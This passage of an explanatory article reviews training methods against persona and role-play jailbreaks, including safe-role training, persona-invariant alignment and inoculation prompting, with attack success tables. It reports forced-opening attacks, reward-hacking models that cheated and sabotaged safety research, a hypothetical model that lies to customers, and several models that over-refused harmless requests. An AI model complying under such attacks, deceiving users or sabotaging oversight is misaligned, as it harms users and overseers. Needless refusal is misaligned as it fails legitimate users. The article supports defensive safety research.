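For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the same amount of text, consisting of ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests. They then tested whether both kinds of model could recover from a forced opening, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and the model must continue it. The table gives average attack success rates for five of the six models. The two forced-opening columns cover fewer sets of requests.

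| Model | Plain refusals | Safe role | Plain refusals, forced opening | Safe role, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 7.7% | 1.8% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 15.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 14.1% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, post-trained | 20.6% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, post-trained | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The safe role had its clearest effect on the forced opening, more than halving the attack's success on all three base models in the table. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal has little other defence when someone else writes the beginning. Pang and colleagues also report that the safe role led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than the plain refusals did.

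The results were much weaker for models that had already been through post-training, the kind companies deploy. Without a forced opening, plain refusals worked better on both models. With a forced opening, the safe role left Qwen2.5 3B more vulnerable than it had been before this training (28.6%, up from 22.5%).

The improvement in the base models also may not be due entirely to the character. The main comparison changed both the refusals and the rest of the training text, and the character's refusals explained what was wrong with the request. Models might have learned to resist a forced opening from those explanations alone.

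Leaving the instructions out of the training prompt also works when the instructions are a written safety policy. To train Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, Reflection generated reasoning and answers with its safety policy in the prompt, had another model rewrite the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy, and then trained Beam on the results without the policy in the prompt (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

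### Answering the same way with and without a persona

Another approach is to stop personas from affecting safety decisions at all. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Persona-Invariant Alignment. The method assumes that a model should be equally likely to respond safely to a harmful request whatever persona comes with it, though the persona may still change the style of the response.

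To train this, they penalise the model for answering differently when a persona is present:

L = average over h and c of KL( p̄(· | h) ‖ p(· | c, h) )

Here h is a harmful request and c is a persona. The model's probabilities for its possible answers are p(· | c, h) with the persona and p̄(· | h) without it. The bar means that training keeps p̄ fixed, so it only moves the answers with the persona toward the answers without it. KL is the divergence from the earlier training formula, and here it grows when the persona makes the model's usual answers unlikely.

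Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and that it refuses a request 99% of the time without a persona. If it refuses 50% of the time when playing a villain, the penalty is about 0.64. Training removes the penalty by cancelling whatever the role adds to the log-odds of complying in the earlier formula.

The same penalty would also cancel the effect of a role that makes the model safer. If a model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time by default and 95% of the time when playing a mother, the penalty is about 0.56, almost as large as for the villain. The method therefore depends on a safe default, and used alone it would train away the kind of protection that Zhou and colleagues found.

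Li and colleagues combine the penalty with two familiar kinds of training. One teaches the model to prefer a safe answer to a harmful one for the same prompt. The other teaches it to imitate helpful answers to ordinary requests, to limit unnecessary refusals. They tested this combination on two small models, using personas that had not appeared in training. The harmless requests came from five benchmarks.

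| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before training | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Attack success after training without the consistency penalty | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| Attack success after the full method | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Harmless requests refused before training | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Harmless requests refused after the full method | 9.1% | 17.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the two familiar kinds of training, whose examples included personas. The consistency penalty roughly halved what was left in Qwen and did less in Llama. This gain is useful, but it doesn't show that safety depends on making the two sets of answers match.

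The full method also made Qwen refuse about 4 more harmless requests in every 100, and Llama about 5 more. Their scores for playing characters hardly changed, so the models had not simply learned to refuse role-play.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Safe-role training includes the role in the prompt when Qwen3-Max writes the answers and removes it when the smaller model learns from them. Inoculation prompting does nearly the opposite. Developers who have to train on data containing some bad behaviour instruct the model to behave that way during training, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

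Suppose the gym trains its model on transcripts from its best retention staff, who are persuasive and friendly but sometimes invent a deadline. A model that imitates them may become the kind of character that lies to customers. If the gym adds an instruction to invent a deadline to each training prompt, the same transcripts show an employee following orders. The model can still learn the friendliness, but it is less likely to learn dishonesty as a general trait.

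The arithmetic of training supports the same conclusion. When a model learns to give one of two answers, each example pushes up the log-odds of that answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the gym model would lie 2% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it (both numbers are invented), the push towards lying is proportional to 0.98 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Because the model already lies most of the time when given the instruction, training on lies changes it less. The changes that do occur may also depend on the instruction being present. In effect, developers are using mismatched generalisation on purpose, to keep bad behaviour learned in training from carrying over to other contexts.

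The idea draws on a control from the insecure-code experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Training on insecure code did not cause broad misbehaviour when the user in the examples asked for the code for a security class. Training on the same code without that request led GPT-4o to give misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time.

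In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues showed the effect with harmless traits. They trained a model on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model still wrote in capitals but mostly in English. The instruction had evidently made the model less likely to learn Spanish as a general habit.

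Anthropic tried the method in reinforcement learning. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the models still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

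That last figure shows that inoculation doesn't remove the bad behaviour when someone asks for it. The gym model might become very good at inventing deadlines on request, and a user or operator who wrote a similar instruction by chance would bring the habit back. Developers also have to know what is wrong with the data to describe it. If nobody has noticed that the transcripts also hide the option to pause a membership, an instruction about deadlines may do nothing to stop the model from learning to hide it. And if the instruction is too broad, such as an order to do whatever keeps the member, the model may tie the friendliness to that instruction as well.

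### Where developers draw the line

Developers want their models to play characters, so their rules have to specify what a character may change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this by giving every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which mostly forbid serious harms, apply whatever the prompt says. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from the company using the model and then those from the user. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them.

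A request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Stronger defaults change only on explicit instruction from someone with enough authority, so a pirate persona can't make the model help with a real kidnapping.

Under the same rules, the model should not let lower-authority text, including its own earlier messages, influence how it interprets higher-authority rules. A model that fully obeyed this would not be swayed by the pressure that builds up as it stays in character. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the document.

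*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, puts more weight on character. A company can give Claude a different name and personality, but it can't use the persona to make Claude abandon its principles. Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, so it should answer truthfully even if its persona has a made-up career like those in Diep's experiment. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor whose values stay the same across roles. Janus rejected the actor comparison as a description of base models, but Anthropic uses it to describe how it wants an assistant to behave.

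Reflection goes further and makes the model's identity a rule. No message may override Beam's top two principles, safety and its core identity as an AI assistant. Accuracy and following instructions come second, and general helpfulness third. Reflection bases the identity rule on research linking departures from the Assistant persona to misaligned behaviour. It therefore trained Beam on ordinary questions about what it is and on attempts to talk it out of its identity.

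Reflection's rule probably concerns the identity Beam returns to when someone needs a straight answer, though read strictly it could also forbid a harmless game in which Beam plays a human detective. Identity is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace rules about conduct, because a model can do harm while keeping its own identity, as Mythos 5 did without anyone telling it to be someone else. A model can also take on another identity without becoming harmful, as with the Marie Curie persona.

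*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gives a small example of a character staying within safe limits. It compares two characters built on the same model, one sceptical and one warm. They gave much the same main advice on two problems, but the sceptical character added precautions, such as keeping records before involving a manager, and offered to step out of character if the user's problem was real. Two characters and two problems are too few to generalise from, but all three developers seem to want characters to make this kind of offer.

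### Whether a safer model ignores legitimate context

The main objection to this kind of training is that the right answer sometimes depends on who is asking and why. An intensive care nurse may need to know what dose of a common drug is dangerous, and a novelist may need a convincing poisoner. A model trained to disregard roles in safety decisions may respond to both as it would to an anonymous stranger.

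Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play attacks also led it to refuse a harmless request. Li and colleagues' models did better because they could still play characters, but they also refused more harmless requests. The published results don't show how those models treat a clinician or a novelist whose context should change the response.

The consistency penalty can affect such people even though it applies only to requests labelled harmful, because the label often depends on the context. The question about a dangerous dose is alarming from a user who has just described feeling hopeless, and routine from a nurse. If the training set pairs the question with a refusal without giving any context, the penalty trains the model to refuse the nurse too. The penalty has little effect on legitimate users if the training set contains only requests that would be harmful from anyone, such as one for help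 making a nerve agent.

How a model should treat a claimed role also depends on how much harm a false claim could enable. If 1 in 100 people who say they are nurses is lying, refusing to give any of them a dose printed in every pharmacology handbook would fail 99 nurses for each liar, who could easily look it up anyway. With a nerve agent recipe, even one liar would be too many, and hardly anyone has a legitimate need to get it from a chatbot. This supports the developers' division between a few fixed rules and many defaults that context can change. It also suggests using persona-invariant training for the fixed rules.

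Training could also use the distinction between statements about the model, such as "You are a ruthless chemist", and statements about the user, such as "I am a nurse". Only statements about the user are evidence of who will receive the answer. Models already treat the two somewhat differently, as Asaad and colleagues found with investors' attitudes. A model could learn to ignore statements about itself on safety questions and still weigh those about the user, although attackers can lie about themselves as easily as they can invent a character for the model.

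The novelist is usually easier to help, because a scene rarely needs instructions that work. A model can write a frightening poisoner while leaving out the dose and the method of preparation. To do this, it has to judge what the text would let a reader do, whatever the subject. Reflection trained Beam partly along these lines. For disguised requests, the model that scored Beam's answers could see the harmful intent behind the disguise. For other requests, it also checked whether Beam had refused something harmless.

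Beam's results show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. During reinforcement learning, the model that taught Beam its safety behaviour got 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, in relative terms. Much of this shift reversed when Reflection combined that model with a second one trained for coding and reasoning.

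The trade-off can change with model size, however. When Reflection increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and method, unnecessary refusals fell by 48.7%, while its success rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. A larger model may be better at telling a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. It is harder to test whether it is also better at telling a real nurse's question from an impostor's, because both can send the same words.
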